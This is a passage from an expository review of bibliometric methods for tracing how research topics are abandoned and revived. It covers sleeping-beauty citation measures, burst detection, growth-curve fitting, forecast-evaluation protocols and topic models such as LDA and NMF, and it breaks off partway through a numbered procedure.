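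The history of inhibin, a hormone from the testes and ovaries that restrains the pituitary gland, shows that tracking citations to a single paper can miss a revival of research. As Garfield recounts, researchers proposed the hormone in 1923, but interest collapsed after some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed. One specialist called the years from 1940 to 1965 the period of "denial of the existence of inhibin". Direct evidence then accumulated, and research flourished from the mid-1970s. Citations to a 1932 paper that named the hormone rose as well, while those to the 1923 paper hardly changed. Because the citation index starts in 1945, it cannot show whether either paper was popular before researchers dropped the question.

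Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, propose a supplement to B that treats early and late peaks separately. They draw a line to each peak from a starting point one year after publication and measure the line's angle. For a peak of c citations t years after the starting point, the angle is arctan(c/t). The paper that was popular, dropped and revived has an early angle of about 84° and a late one of about 48°. Raising its last citation count from 9 to 11 increases the late angle only to 54°, whereas B rises from −0.2 to 24.2.

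They applied this to 166,870 natural-science articles from 1980, with citations up to 2015. Five had an early citation peak, a long lull and a second peak. Their B values ranged from −0.3 to 7.8, too low to stand out in a ranking. Two of the five concern Saturn's magnetosphere, so they may reflect the revival of a single subject. The criteria required more than 20 citations over four years at each peak and at least ten years between peaks, so milder cases are not necessarily rare.

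The angle barely distinguishes between large peaks. For example, 100 citations in the same early year would give 89° rather than 84°. It also needs thresholds to decide which peaks count, and B was designed to avoid thresholds. Restarting B from the bottom of the dip raises the same problem, because the result depends on the year chosen. For the paper above, restarting in year 4 gives about 12.1 and in year 5 about 6.1.

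### How rare late recognition is

Glänzel and Garfield call late recognition rare, while Ke and colleagues say it is not exceptional. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, ran 72 versions of a search on physics papers. The loosest, which required five years of deep sleep and then at least five citations a year for two years, found 3,994 sleeping beauties. A search for papers with no citations for ten years and then at least 20 a year found none.

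Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact*, used a similar search on about 7.2 million medical papers. The estimates from the various searches differ by a factor of more than 30:

| Study | Neglect | Recognition | Found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan, 2004 | at most 1 citation a year for 10 years | at least 21 in the next 4 years | 48 of about 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
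| Glänzel and colleagues | at most 1 citation in 3 years | at least 50 by 2000, and 10 times the journal average | 60 of about 450,000 | 1.3 |
| Ye and Bornmann | at most 2 citations a year between peaks | more than 20 in 4 years at the late peak | 126 of 166,870 | 7.6 |
| van Raan and Winnink | at most 1 citation a year for 5 years | at least 5 a year for 5 years | 5,247 of about 4,290,000 | 12 |
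| van Raan, 2015, loosest search | at most 1 citation a year for 5 years | at least 5 a year for 2 years | 3,994 of 2,409,619 | 17 |

The last two rates look higher partly because they count only papers that were neglected at first.

The length of a paper's sleep is hard to determine. In an example from Van Raan and Winnink, a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10, 15, 11 and 10 qualifies as a five-year, a six-year and a seven-year sleeper. In the physics data, a search for ten-year sleepers found a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms that had slept for almost 15 years. The search included it because its many citations in the last year of the ten-year awakening period raised the average for the whole period.

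The distribution of B falls smoothly from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap that could serve as a natural cutoff. The top 1% of the Web of Science papers begins at B = 33.2, so the paper in the worked example would just qualify with 13 citations in ten years, though few people would call that an important rediscovery. Van Raan had already described a continuous distribution in 2004, while still concluding that sleeping beauties were few.

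Ke and colleagues also provide evidence that the extreme scores are not accidents. They built two artificial versions of the physics citation network. In one, they reshuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and allowing no paper to cite a later one. The highest B was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. In the other, they rebuilt the network year by year, with new papers more likely to cite those that already had many citations. The scores again covered a much smaller range than the real ones. Growth of the literature and the advantage of already being highly cited therefore cannot explain the most extreme cases. But neither model includes research topics, so neither allows for a discovery that suddenly makes a group of old papers relevant.

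Growth in the literature may still inflate individual scores. Of the 15 papers with the highest B in the Web of Science, 13 have awakening years between 1994 and 2007, in data covering 1900 to 2011. Older papers have had more time to go largely uncited, and the large recent literature can give them higher citation peaks. Ke and colleagues warn against comparing B between papers of different ages or disciplines.

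The rate of late recognition depends as much on the comparison group as on the definition of neglect. Garfield's 20 papers out of the 750 most cited amount to 267 per 10,000, about 200 times the rate that he and Glänzel later reported. His loose definition of neglect explains some of the difference. Most papers never become important, and including them all makes late recognition look rarer than it is among papers that do. The rate among important papers is more useful to someone searching old literature for valuable neglected ideas.

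Glänzel and Garfield also write that a paper without citations in its first three to five years has a low chance of ever being cited. The figures from the underlying study do not support this for the three-year cutoff. The share of 1980 papers with at least one citation rose from 60% by the end of 1982 to 78.5% by 2000, so about 46% of those uncited after three years were cited later. However, papers that start slowly rarely become heavily cited. Only 0.3% of papers with no citations by the end of 1984 had more than 15 by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers.

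The two sides also had different purposes. Glänzel and Garfield were defending the use of short-term citation counts to evaluate scientists, for which a few exceptions per 10,000 papers hardly matter. Ke and colleagues present their results as evidence against such counts. *Revisiting delayed recognition in science* (2024), a large-scale study, discusses delayed recognition as part of how scientific impact and innovation develop.

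### Princes

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper recognised only after long neglect, and its "prince" is the later paper credited with drawing attention to it. The most extreme sleeping beauty in van Raan's 2004 study was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. It received no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The prince was a paper by Joseph Polchinski, who had rediscovered the phenomenon that Romans described. A colleague then remembered the earlier paper, which came from the same institute. By van Raan's account, the whole field of supergravity had been dormant too, so the neglect of the paper matches the neglect of a research question unusually well.

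Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, describe how a neglected paper, or "sleeping beauty", usually gains recognition. At first it looks like any other paper with few citations. Then a researcher sees its importance and cites it in a later paper, the "prince", and others begin to cite the two together. Finally, a new subfield may form around the pair. The average gap between the two papers ranged from 16.0 to 27.9 years across the parts of the dataset. Miura and colleagues point out that this is about half the period the dataset covers, so the length of a typical "sleep" may depend as much on how far back the records go as on how scientists behave.

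Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition was itself slow to gain citations. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, searched Google Scholar, Scopus, the Web of Science and Garfield's online archive and found 234 citations to it, including 20 that Garfield had made in later columns. Without self-citations, the essay had only 10 citations from 1980 to 2004. It then received 3, 7, 7 and 3 annually from 2007 to 2010, and reached 19 in both 2018 and 2023.

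Whether the essay counts as late recognition depends on the definition. It fails Garfield's test because it had almost no citations at age 20. Mir and Ausloos call it a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, but it received 20 citations in the four years of awakening, one short of the minimum in van Raan's 2004 study. Its citation peak is tied between two years, so it has two beauty coefficients, 159.55 and 144.62. Both would be in the top 0.1% of the Web of Science papers that Ke's team scored, although Mir and Ausloos counted citations from a wider range of sources.

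Van Raan's 2004 paper has been named as the "prince" that brought Garfield's neglected essay to attention. Its three references do not include the essay, so it cannot have led readers there directly. The evidence for its role is that 141 of the essay's 187 later citations, about 75%, come from works that also cite van Raan. This fits the idea that the memorable name "sleeping beauty" made the subject popular and that newcomers then looked up its history. But people writing about a subject tend to cite the same few background works, so these shared citations do not show that van Raan's paper caused the essay's rediscovery. Glänzel and Garfield's article, also published in 2004, does cite the essay.

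Work on the question in Garfield's 1980 essay continued while the essay itself was rarely cited. Garfield wrote 26 articles about delayed recognition between 1970 and 2004, 23 of them in *Current Contents*, a magazine that he owned and edited. The Web of Science and Scopus do not list any of those 23 as citing the 1980 essay. For much of this period, Garfield pursued the question steadily in a magazine that the main databases covered badly, and nearly everyone else ignored the question.

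A paper can also gain recognition late without anyone returning to its question. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of how conflict split a small social group. It attracted little notice for about 30 years, until Girvan and Newman used its data to test a method for finding communities in networks. Network scientists then adopted the data as a standard test case, but this does not mean that they took up Zachary's question about conflict. Many of the highest-scoring papers are similarly useful for a recipe, formula or statistical technique. The second-highest, from 1958, describes how to make graphite oxide.

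Such borrowing often crosses disciplines. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B in the Web of Science, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Ke and colleagues suggest that a whole community in another field suddenly finds such a paper relevant. A search limited to the original field could miss most of the awakening, and so could a search limited to scientific papers. Van Raan found that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics awoke when patents mentioned them, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

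Several papers on one problem that awaken together are much better evidence of a revived question than a single paper is. Five of Redner's revived classics, published between 1951 and 1960, deal with the same magnetic mechanism in manganese compounds, and all five have an awakening time of 1994. Redner attributes their return to new ways of making and measuring thin films, and to the size and catchy name of an effect that the mechanism explains, "colossal magnetoresistance". Linking papers by their citations can reveal such groups. Main path analysis, which follows the most-travelled citation routes through a literature, can help show how an awakening spread.

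### Predicting an awakening

A reliable forecast would let researchers look for promising abandoned work before anyone else revives it. The main obstacle is that neglected papers are seldom revived. In the medical data, only about 1 in 800 papers with few citations in their first five years became sleeping beauties in the next five. Even if a test identified 99% of these papers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, only about 11% of the papers it flagged would become sleeping beauties.

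The longer a paper goes uncited, the less likely it is to be well cited later. Glänzel and colleagues found that papers first cited six years after publication collected about 14% as many citations a year as those cited immediately, and papers first cited after eleven years collected 11% as many. An author's other work gives little help in identifying papers that will be recognised late, because most of the late-recognised papers they examined came from people whose other successful papers had been cited promptly.

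A small rise in citations may be an early sign that a neglected paper is about to be recognised. When van Raan and Winnink averaged the citation histories of medical sleeping beauties from 2000, they saw a slow, small rise during the sleep and then an abrupt one. But they had selected only papers that woke, so the average does not show how many other papers had the same small rise and went no further. A forecast would need that number. The definition of a sleeping beauty may also produce some of the pattern, because a paper that starts to wake in its fifth year can still be counted as having slept for five years.

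The general conditions for awakening may change too. The share of medical papers that became five-year sleepers doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then stopped rising, and by 2007 had returned to about its level of twenty years earlier. Van Raan and Winnink suspect that easier access to the literature ended the increase, though they did not test this. If they are right, a forecasting rule based on papers from the 1980s could overestimate how often newer papers will wake.

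## Counting a topic's papers year by year

A paper's citations can rise without anyone returning to its question, so studies of abandonment and revival often count all the papers on a topic instead. Researchers choose a rule for which papers belong to the topic, apply it to a fixed corpus and count the matches for each year. The counting is easy, so most mistakes come from the rule or the corpus.

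### Terms, tags and codes

The easiest way to identify a topic's papers is to search for terms. *Trends in condensed matter physics* searches abstracts for combinations of keywords, including variants such as "superconductor" and "superconductivity". But terms go out of date. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, start from the hypothesis that a new technology's vocabulary becomes more specialised and changes into new, related terms.

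Anyone who submits a paper to arXiv, a large open archive of preprints, picks subject tags from a fixed list. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) used these tags in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* to follow 175 fields across 1.46 million papers. The tags are consistent but broad. One covers all of combinatorics, so many questions could come and go without visibly changing its yearly paper count.

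Other databases assign subject codes themselves. PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, uses an official vocabulary called MeSH. Its codes don't depend on an author's wording, but they can arrive late. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) dates the rise of spatial transcriptomics (mapping which genes are active where in a tissue) to December 2018, but MeSH had no code for it until January 2026. A new code can also make an existing topic appear to start suddenly on a graph. Gracia found one that had 1,411 papers on the day it was created. Around 2022, software took over MeSH indexing from people, so a series that spans the change may shift for reasons unrelated to research.

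Ambiguous names can especially mislead studies of revival, because they can create the appearance of an earlier wave of work. Gracia found that an automatic annotation service had tagged papers from before 2020 with the concept COVID-19 because they mentioned the 2003 SARS epidemic. A graph of those papers could show a small wave, a lull and an enormous return, although nobody could have studied the disease earlier. Gracia's remedy is to read the oldest papers in any series built by matching words.

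### When count and share disagree

Suppose a topic has 40 of the 400 papers in a corpus one year, and 60 of 3,000 some years later. Its count has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 10% to 2%. It would have needed 300 papers to keep its share.

A convincing case for abandonment needs a fall in the number of papers published on the question each year. If 60 papers a year still address it, people are still working on it, even if those papers make up a smaller share of the field than before. Evidence of revival is convincing only if the share rises along with the count, because most counts rise when the whole literature grows.

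The count can also mislead if the corpus grew by adding journals or attracting new groups of authors. Some of the 60 papers might then be of a kind that existed earlier but lay outside the corpus, so the amount of work on the topic could even have fallen. Counting only papers from sources that the corpus covered throughout would reveal this.

Zhou and colleagues found a milder disagreement between count and share when they looked for emerging topics in AI. One candidate was "client drift", a problem in federated learning, where many devices train a model together without pooling their data. The number of papers on it rose, but its share went from 0.32% to 0.41% and back to 0.33%, so they did not classify it as a rising line of work.

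A share also depends on which papers make up the total. Zhou and colleagues tracked another idea, prototype-based federated learning, in two overlapping corpora. The corpus on federated deep learning had one paper on the idea in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023, and they rejected it as too erratic. The broader corpus on federated machine learning had one in 2022 and three in 2023, and they accepted it as a genuine early signal. A difference of one or two papers led to opposite conclusions, which is a reason to distrust both.

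A field with constant output quickly loses share in a fast-growing archive. The number of papers on arXiv doubled about every six years in the period that Singh and colleagues studied, so such a field would have lost half its share with each doubling. They describe a shift in research interests from high-energy physics towards computer science. Part of this shift probably reflects changes in who uses the archive, since high-energy physicists were among its first users and other groups joined later.

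### Detecting bursts

A burst is a period in which papers on a topic arrive unusually fast. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced a well-known method for finding bursts, originally to organise a large collection of personal email. In the simplest version, a topic is in one of two states, low or high. Papers arrive at an average rate α, which is larger in the high state. The gap x between consecutive papers has probability density αe^(−αx), so short gaps are more likely than long ones. Before each paper, the topic switches state with a small probability p.

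The method then looks for the sequence of states that best explains the observed gaps. This is the sequence with the lowest cost:

cost = b · ln((1 − p)/p) + sum over all gaps of (αx − ln α)

Here b is the number of switches, and α is the rate of the state assigned to each gap. The first term discourages switching, and the second discourages states that fit the gaps badly.

For example, let the low rate be one paper a month, the high rate three, and p = 0.1. Each switch between states then adds a penalty of ln 9, or about 2.2. A gap of 0.2 months (six days) adds 0.2 to the total penalty in the low state and 0.6 − ln 3, or about −0.5, in the high state, so assigning it to the high state lowers the total by 0.7. Switching up and back down adds 4.4, so a burst requires seven such gaps in a row. Three or four papers in quick succession, perhaps from a single conference, are too few. At the end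 of the record, four such gaps are enough because no switch back is needed. The newest data therefore trigger a burst more easily than older data.

Kleinberg's full version has a series of states with increasing rates, so that a long, mild burst can contain shorter, more intense ones. The lowest state has the average rate of the whole record. Tatti argues in *Discovering bursts revisited* that it is suboptimal to set the lowest rate this way or to leave the user to choose how much the rate increases from one state to the next. For a study of abandonment, the main weakness is that no state has a rate below the average, so a decade without papers gets the same label as a decade of ordinary activity.

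Kleinberg applied burst detection to several decades of research-paper titles and found that bursts roughly matched the appearance and disappearance of certain terms. In *Author and Keyword Bursts as Indicators*, Kenekayoro (2020) proposes bursts as signs of dying trends as well as emerging ones. But the end of a burst shows only that a topic has returned to its usual rate, so someone would still have to check whether papers kept appearing.

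This version uses only the gaps between papers, so it also can't separate growth of the literature from growing interest in the topic. If a topic keeps a constant share of a literature that doubles every six years, the gaps between its papers halve every six years, and the latest years can look like a burst.

Another method, adapted from stock-market analysis, accounts for growth in the literature by using a topic's share of each year's papers. It compares a short-term moving average of this share with a long-term one. The short-term average responds faster, so it rises above the long-term average when interest grows and drops below it when interest fades. Suppose a topic's share is 1% for six years and then 2%, 3%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The three-year average is above the six-year average in years 7 to 10, equal to it in year 11 and below it in year 12. The decline therefore shows up three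 years after the share was last at its peak.

Unlike Kleinberg's method, this one has an explicit signal for decline, but it measures changes in a topic's share, not the size of that share. After six years with no papers, a topic's two averages are both zero. The averages are also equal for a topic with a large, steady share, so the method can't distinguish the two cases. A search for dormant topics must therefore also check the share itself.

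### Curves that rise and fall once

In 2021, researchers used the moving-average method to pick 200 trending topics from 5.4 million abstracts published between 1975 and 2017 in computer science, particle physics, mental health and cancer research. For each field, they scored words and phrases by how sharply their shares rose, grouped terms that often occurred together, and kept the 50 highest-scoring groups. They also cleaned the lists by hand because one supposed trend was a publisher's copyright notice.

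They then compared two S-shaped curves for the total number of papers published on a topic by a given year. Under the logistic curve, half of the papers appear before the peak year and half after. Under the Gompertz curve, about 37% appear before the peak and 63% after. The Gompertz curve fitted better on average, which suggests that topics usually rise faster than they decline.

Singh and colleagues fitted the yearly shares of arXiv fields with a curve called the Gumbel distribution:

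G(t) = (1/β) · exp(−(t − α)/β) · exp(−exp(−(t − α)/β))

In this formula, t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak and β sets the width of the curve. The Gumbel curve is the slope of a Gompertz curve, so the two studies use the same shape despite defining topics differently. With β = 5 years, a field has about 1% of its peak share ten years before the peak and 32% ten years after. A field that has lost two thirds of its peak share in a decade may therefore be following the normal pattern.

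Singh and colleagues found that the curve fitted 66 of 72 fields (92%), but they had selected those 72 from an original 175. They kept a field only if it had at least ten years of activity, if its peak was at least three years from either end of the data, and if a statistical test did not detect more than one peak. The 66 fields are only 38% of the original set. The last condition excluded revivals by design, so the result does not show how often fields revive. They suggest adding several curves together to capture separate "waves" of interest, but they did not try this.

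Some topics don't follow the curve because they never decline. In the condensed-matter study, silicon and density functional theory (a method for calculating the properties of materials) kept growing. In the 2021 study of abstracts, magnetic resonance imaging and the polymerase chain reaction (a technique for copying DNA) barely declined for decades in cancer research, perhaps because they had become everyday tools. Papers on many other questions mention such tools, so a high count does not show that anyone is still studying the technique itself.

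The two studies also differ on whether topics now fade faster. In condensed-matter physics, later topics seemed to have much shorter lives. Among the 200 topics, those that peaked later lasted slightly longer in all four fields, although the relationship was weak. The median duration was about a decade longer in cancer and mental-health research than in computer science and particle physics, so a gap in publication that would suggest abandonment in computer science may be normal in medicine.

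### Second peaks

The formula for a single rise and fall cannot represent a revival without an added term. The condensed-matter study added a constant for superconductivity because the subject already had an active community when its second wave began in 1986. The constant represents that earlier level of activity and is zero for every other topic. This adjustment works when someone already knows the topic's history, but it does not detect a revival.

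The 2021 study used a more general model, the sum of two Gompertz curves, and fitted it to every topic. The two-peak curve had a smaller error in 157 of 200 cases. This is weak evidence of second peaks, because the curve has six adjustable parameters instead of three and can fit random variation.

The best possible fit with two peaks should never be worse than the best with one, since the second peak can shrink to nothing. The other 43 cases must therefore result from the fitting procedure or its limits on the parameters. So neither number measures how many topics revived.

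The researchers also looked at individual graphs. They preferred a single peak for "big data" and found "cloud" ambiguous, but "internet" and "recurrent" clearly needed two peaks. They concluded that a topic should count as having several peaks only if the second curve reduces the error by more than a set threshold, and chose 0.005 by trial for their illustrations. This excludes trivial improvements, but the threshold still reflects their judgement of what looks like a second peak.

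Penalizing extra parameters would rely less on visual judgment. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common penalty, three extra parameters are justified over 43 years of data only if they reduce the mean squared error by at least 13%. Even this threshold is lenient here, because it assumes that errors in neighbouring years are independent. A stricter test would fit both curves to the earlier years and compare their predictions for the later ones.

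A real second peak in a term's use may not mean that a research question was revived. "Recurrent" is both an ordinary adjective and part of the name of a type of neural network, so its peaks could come from unrelated subjects. "Higgs", which also had more than one peak in particle physics, is a better candidate for a revived question because the word is far more specific.

The 200 topics are also a poor sample for estimating how common revivals are. All of them had risen sharply enough to rank among the 50 strongest trends in their field. A small question that a few people pursued, dropped and resumed would not have made the list.

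### Resurgence in 250 years of mathematics

A long record should make revivals easier to see. In *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph*, Susanti and Schubotz (2026) converted a database of about four million mathematical publications from 1763 to 2026 into a graph that links papers, authors, keywords and expert-assigned subject codes. One proposed use of the graph is to find ideas that flourished, declined and returned.

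For example, publication counts by decade follow different patterns in two large areas, probability and logic. Activity in probability increased throughout the twentieth century. Activity in logic rose markedly in the 1930s, the decade of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, then fell for a time and grew again from the 1970s.

The second rise in logic includes work on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, and on connections with computer science. Much of this work probably addressed new questions rather than those of the 1930s. The database could also account for part of the first rise, since the reviewing service behind it began in 1931. However, the number of probability papers in the same database did not rise and fall in the same way, which counts against that explanation.

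Susanti and Schubotz present such patterns as starting points for historians and do not claim to establish influence. A historian would still need to find out which questions people dropped, whether later mathematicians knew of the earlier work, and why they returned to it. Nobody has measured the queries' accuracy either, because there is no list of true and false resurgences to check the results against.

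### Testing detectors of emerging topics

Most tests of topic detectors concern emergence, the rapid growth of a topic. These tests are still useful for studying decline and revival because they show how easily a detector can look better than it is.

Gracia found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists, and proposes a protocol for judging such lists. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the date of the forecast, the topics eligible for the list, the rule for success and failure, and a comparison with topics drawn at random from the same eligible group. The list has a fixed length of twenty, so nobody can extend it until it includes a success. Gracia also publishes a digital fingerprint of each list with a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that the list existed on that date without revealing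 its contents.

The rule compares a topic's yearly paper count three years after the forecast with its count in the year before the forecast. A topic succeeds if its count has at least tripled and has reached 100. It fails if the count has fallen by 30% or more. Of all the PubMed topics Gracia tracked, 1.4% succeeded and 9.4% failed, while the median topic grew by 18%.

The 9.4% is a useful base rate for studies of abandonment. In a similar corpus, it would be normal for about one topic in eleven to decline by 30% in a few years. But the rate varies widely with the period, from 3.6% for forecasts dated 2017 to 15.8% for those dated 2022, when the COVID-19 literature dominated the results. A 30% fall is also far from abandonment, since a topic with 1,000 papers a year would still have 700.

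Gracia ran some public methods on all the tracked topics. Each method chose twenty topics a year for six years, 120 places in all:

| How the topics were chosen | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Kleinberg's burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Burst detection found 25 times as many successes as a random choice, but it was no better than a random choice at avoiding topics that would soon shrink. Choosing the topics with the fastest recent growth was much worse, with 39% of the 120 choices shrinking by 30% or more, compared with about 9% by chance. A sudden rise is therefore poor evidence of a lasting one, and anyone claiming a revival should wait to see whether the attention persists.

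Gracia's own detector had 85 successes and 3 failures. It first narrows the field to a group of promising candidates, and random choices from that group would have produced 26.7 successes and 15.1 failures. The detector therefore had 3.2 times as many successes as random choices from the same group. This is a fairer comparison than with random choices from all topics, which would have produced one success for every 47 of the detector's.

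Even this result is retrospective, because Gracia developed the detector over months while already knowing the outcomes. To check whether trying many methods could have produced the result by luck, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and kept the best-performing method each time. The best method never exceeded 47 successes. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check does not rule out information leaking from the future. One revision of the detector did well partly because its test used data up to 2025, so its judgments of topics from 2021 reflected the later collapse of the COVID-19 literature. It did much worse without the later data.

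Outsiders cannot rebuild the detector because its specification is unpublished. Gracia also has a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists. Six sealed forecasts should provide better evidence, although only two use exactly the method that scored 85 and 3. Five are due to be judged in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030.

A few other researchers have tested forecasts on later data. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) proposes an early-warning sign of rapid growth in AI topics. According to Gracia, the criteria were fixed on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested on data from 2023 to 2025. They flagged 63% of the topics that took off, but only 27% of the flagged topics took off, about twice the 13.5% rate for all topics.

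Zhou and colleagues asked AI systems to identify the forerunners of 25 established topics, using only evidence from before 2024. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the proportion of answers that were right with the proportion of known forerunners found. The best system scored 10.1%. The scoring may be too harsh, because two people reviewed 100 answers that had counted as wrong, and one judged 57% of them plausible and the other 49%.

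Seven of the 25 topics had no forerunner that met the criteria, so the correct answer for those topics was none. Every system named some anyway, giving between 3 and 13 answers for each set of problems or methods. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure to abstain, but their instructions asked for at least ten answers, so the result does not show whether the systems would have abstained if told they could. Any detector that must fill a list of fixed length has the same problem. Gracia's, for example, will always return twenty topics, even in a year when none belongs on the list.

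### No equivalent test for revival

No comparable test appears to check whether a detector can pick out abandoned topics that will revive. The two-peak curves describe completed histories, and the zbMATH queries have no scoring. Gracia's rule doesn't separate new topics from old ones, so some of its successes could be revivals, but nobody has counted them.

The protocol would need three changes to test revival. Eligible topics would be those that had once been active and then stayed below a set level for several years. Success would mean a lasting return, for instance three consecutive years above a fraction of the old peak, with a rise in share as well as count. The threshold of 100 papers a year would have to be much lower, since it excludes most specialised questions. Someone would also have to read a sample of the papers to check that the old question had returned.

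Such a test would need many forecasts. Suppose that 2% of dormant topics revive within the period. A random list of twenty would contain 0.4 revivals on average, and a list from a detector five times better would contain two. But a random list would contain two or more about 6% of the time, so one list would not be enough to distinguish the detector from chance. Five independent lists would give a much clearer answer, because the detector would be expected to find ten revivals and random selection only two. But lists from consecutive years are not independent, because many of the same dormant topics would be eligible each time.

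## Topic models that compare a field before and after a change

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Unlike yearly counts, it doesn't depend on terms, tags or codes that someone chose in advance, so researchers can compare a field before and after an event without first deciding what its topics were. But people still have to interpret the groups, and a group can disappear while work on its question continues.

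### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document as a mixture of topics. Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, give the example of a journal that publishes only mathematics and neuroscience. Words such as "theory" and "space" have a high probability in one topic, "synaptic" and "hippocampal" have a high probability in the other, and a paper on computational neuroscience mixes the two. With T topics, the probability that a given position in a document holds the word w is

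P(w) = sum from j = 1 to T of P(w | topic j) · P(topic j)

The first factor measures how typical the word is of topic j, and the second measures how much of the document comes from topic j. Only the words are visible, so a program has to estimate both factors from them.

Griffiths and Steyvers use a procedure called Gibbs sampling. The program gives every word in every document a provisional topic, then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them. It chooses topic j with a probability proportional to

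(this word's share of all words in topic j) × (topic j's share of the other words in this document)

Small added constants keep the probabilities above zero. Suppose "network" makes up 1% of a neuroscience topic and 3% of a computing topic, and the rest of the document is 80% neuroscience and 20% computing. Multiplying the word's share of each topic by the topic's share of the document gives 0.008 and 0.006, so the program assigns the word to neuroscience with a probability of 57%. After many passes, words that often occur together end up in the same topics. People then name each topic from its most probable words.

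Griffiths and Steyvers applied LDA to all 28,154 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published from 1991 to 2001. They tried eight settings between 50 and 1,000 topics, and 300 topics fit the words best. Of these, 54 rose and 50 fell so steadily that chance alone would rarely produce even one such trend among 300 topics. The steepest rises were in climate change, gene knockout techniques and programmed cell death. The steepest falls were in sequencing and cloning, structural biology and immunology. These last three had been very popular around 1991 and biologists had not abandoned them, so a topic that falls by this measure can still be a large one.

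Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, applied LDA to about 12,500 papers in computational linguistics. Probabilistic methods became more common from 1988, while research on semantics declined sharply between 1978 and 2001 and then possibly recovered. To check whether researchers had only moved from one approach to semantics to another, Hall and colleagues added nine related topics together. The total also fell steeply, which makes that explanation less likely. They left open whether semantics had recovered until they could add papers from 2007 and 2008.

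They also found a huge spike in speech recognition from 1989 to 1994, which looked like a line of research that people took up and soon dropped. Those were exactly the years of a US-funded workshop series on speech and language, whose papers were in the archive. The spike therefore mostly reflects a change in the corpus, which a topic model can't distinguish from a change in researchers' interests.

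### Letting a topic's words change

LDA ignores publication dates. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) distinguishes two ways of adding them. One can fit an undated model and compare the years afterwards, as in the *PNAS* and linguistics studies, or build time into the model itself. David Blei and John Lafferty did the latter in 2006 with the dynamic topic model. It gives each topic k a list of word scores for each year t, and assumes that the scores drift:

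β(t, k) = β(t − 1, k) + random noise with variance σ²

The program turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A topic about communication could begin with words about fax machines and end with words about the internet. A small σ² keeps a topic's words nearly fixed, and a large one lets them change quickly.

In *Topics and Trends in Cognitive Science (2000-2017)*, Rothe, Rich and Li (2018) fitted this model with 20 topics to 6,920 papers from the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. The share of the neural-network topic fell and then began to recover. Within the topic, the words "connectionist", "node" and "output" became less common, and "brain", "neuron" and "layer" more common. Its most typical papers up to 2005 were mainly connectionist models of thinking, while those after 2012 dealt more with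 biological neurons and circuits. The recovery may therefore be a revival of neural networks as a subject but not of the earlier question.

The dynamic topic model also assumes some of the continuity that appears in its results. Every topic exists in every year, and *The Importance of Being Clustered* (2017) objects that a fixed number of topics cannot show topics appearing or disappearing. Hall and colleagues decided against the model because it penalises large changes from one year to the next, which a sudden abandonment would produce. When Rothe and colleagues trained it on only a few years of the conference data, it did far worse than plain LDA at predicting the next year's words, and by 2017 it had only caught up. Blei and Lafferty had found the opposite pattern in articles from the journal *Science*.

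Topic models can also estimate the influence of a single paper. The University of Chicago's *A new model reveals forgotten influencers and "sleeping beauties" of science* describes a model that simulates how later papers would have been worded without that paper. This could help find ideas that people use without citing.

### Cognitive science before and after 2012

Cheng, Foster and Lee (2022), in *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields*, set out to detect vanished topics directly. They divided cognitive science papers at 2012, when a paper on the image-recognition program AlexNet revived neural networks in AI. From 258,039 papers tagged as cognitive science, they kept 59,384 that an earlier analysis had rated as important and that had references and a usable abstract. Of these, 26,859 came before the split and 32,525 after.

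They found the topics with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), choosing it because earlier comparisons had found its topics more stable and easier to interpret than LDA's, especially for short texts. NMF starts from a table X with a row for each word and a column for each abstract. An entry is large if the word is frequent in that abstract but rare in the others. The program then looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product is as close as possible to X:

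X ≈ WH

W contains the weight of each word in each topic, and H contains the weight of each topic in each abstract. No entry can be negative, so the program can only build each abstract by adding topics. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022) used NMF on machine-learning papers and obtained 22 topics, one of which had "policy", "reinforcement" and "agent" as its leading words.

Cheng and colleagues ran NMF separately on the earlier papers, the later papers and the whole corpus, with 50 topics each time, and assigned each paper to its strongest topic. The earlier and later topics come from different runs, so nothing links them directly. The topics from the whole corpus, called reference clusters, provide the link:

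1. For each earlier or later topic, count how many of its papers fall into each of the 50 reference clusters. This gives a list of 50 numbers.
2. Compare each earlier topic with each later one by the cosine similarity of their lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the topics have no reference cluster in common.
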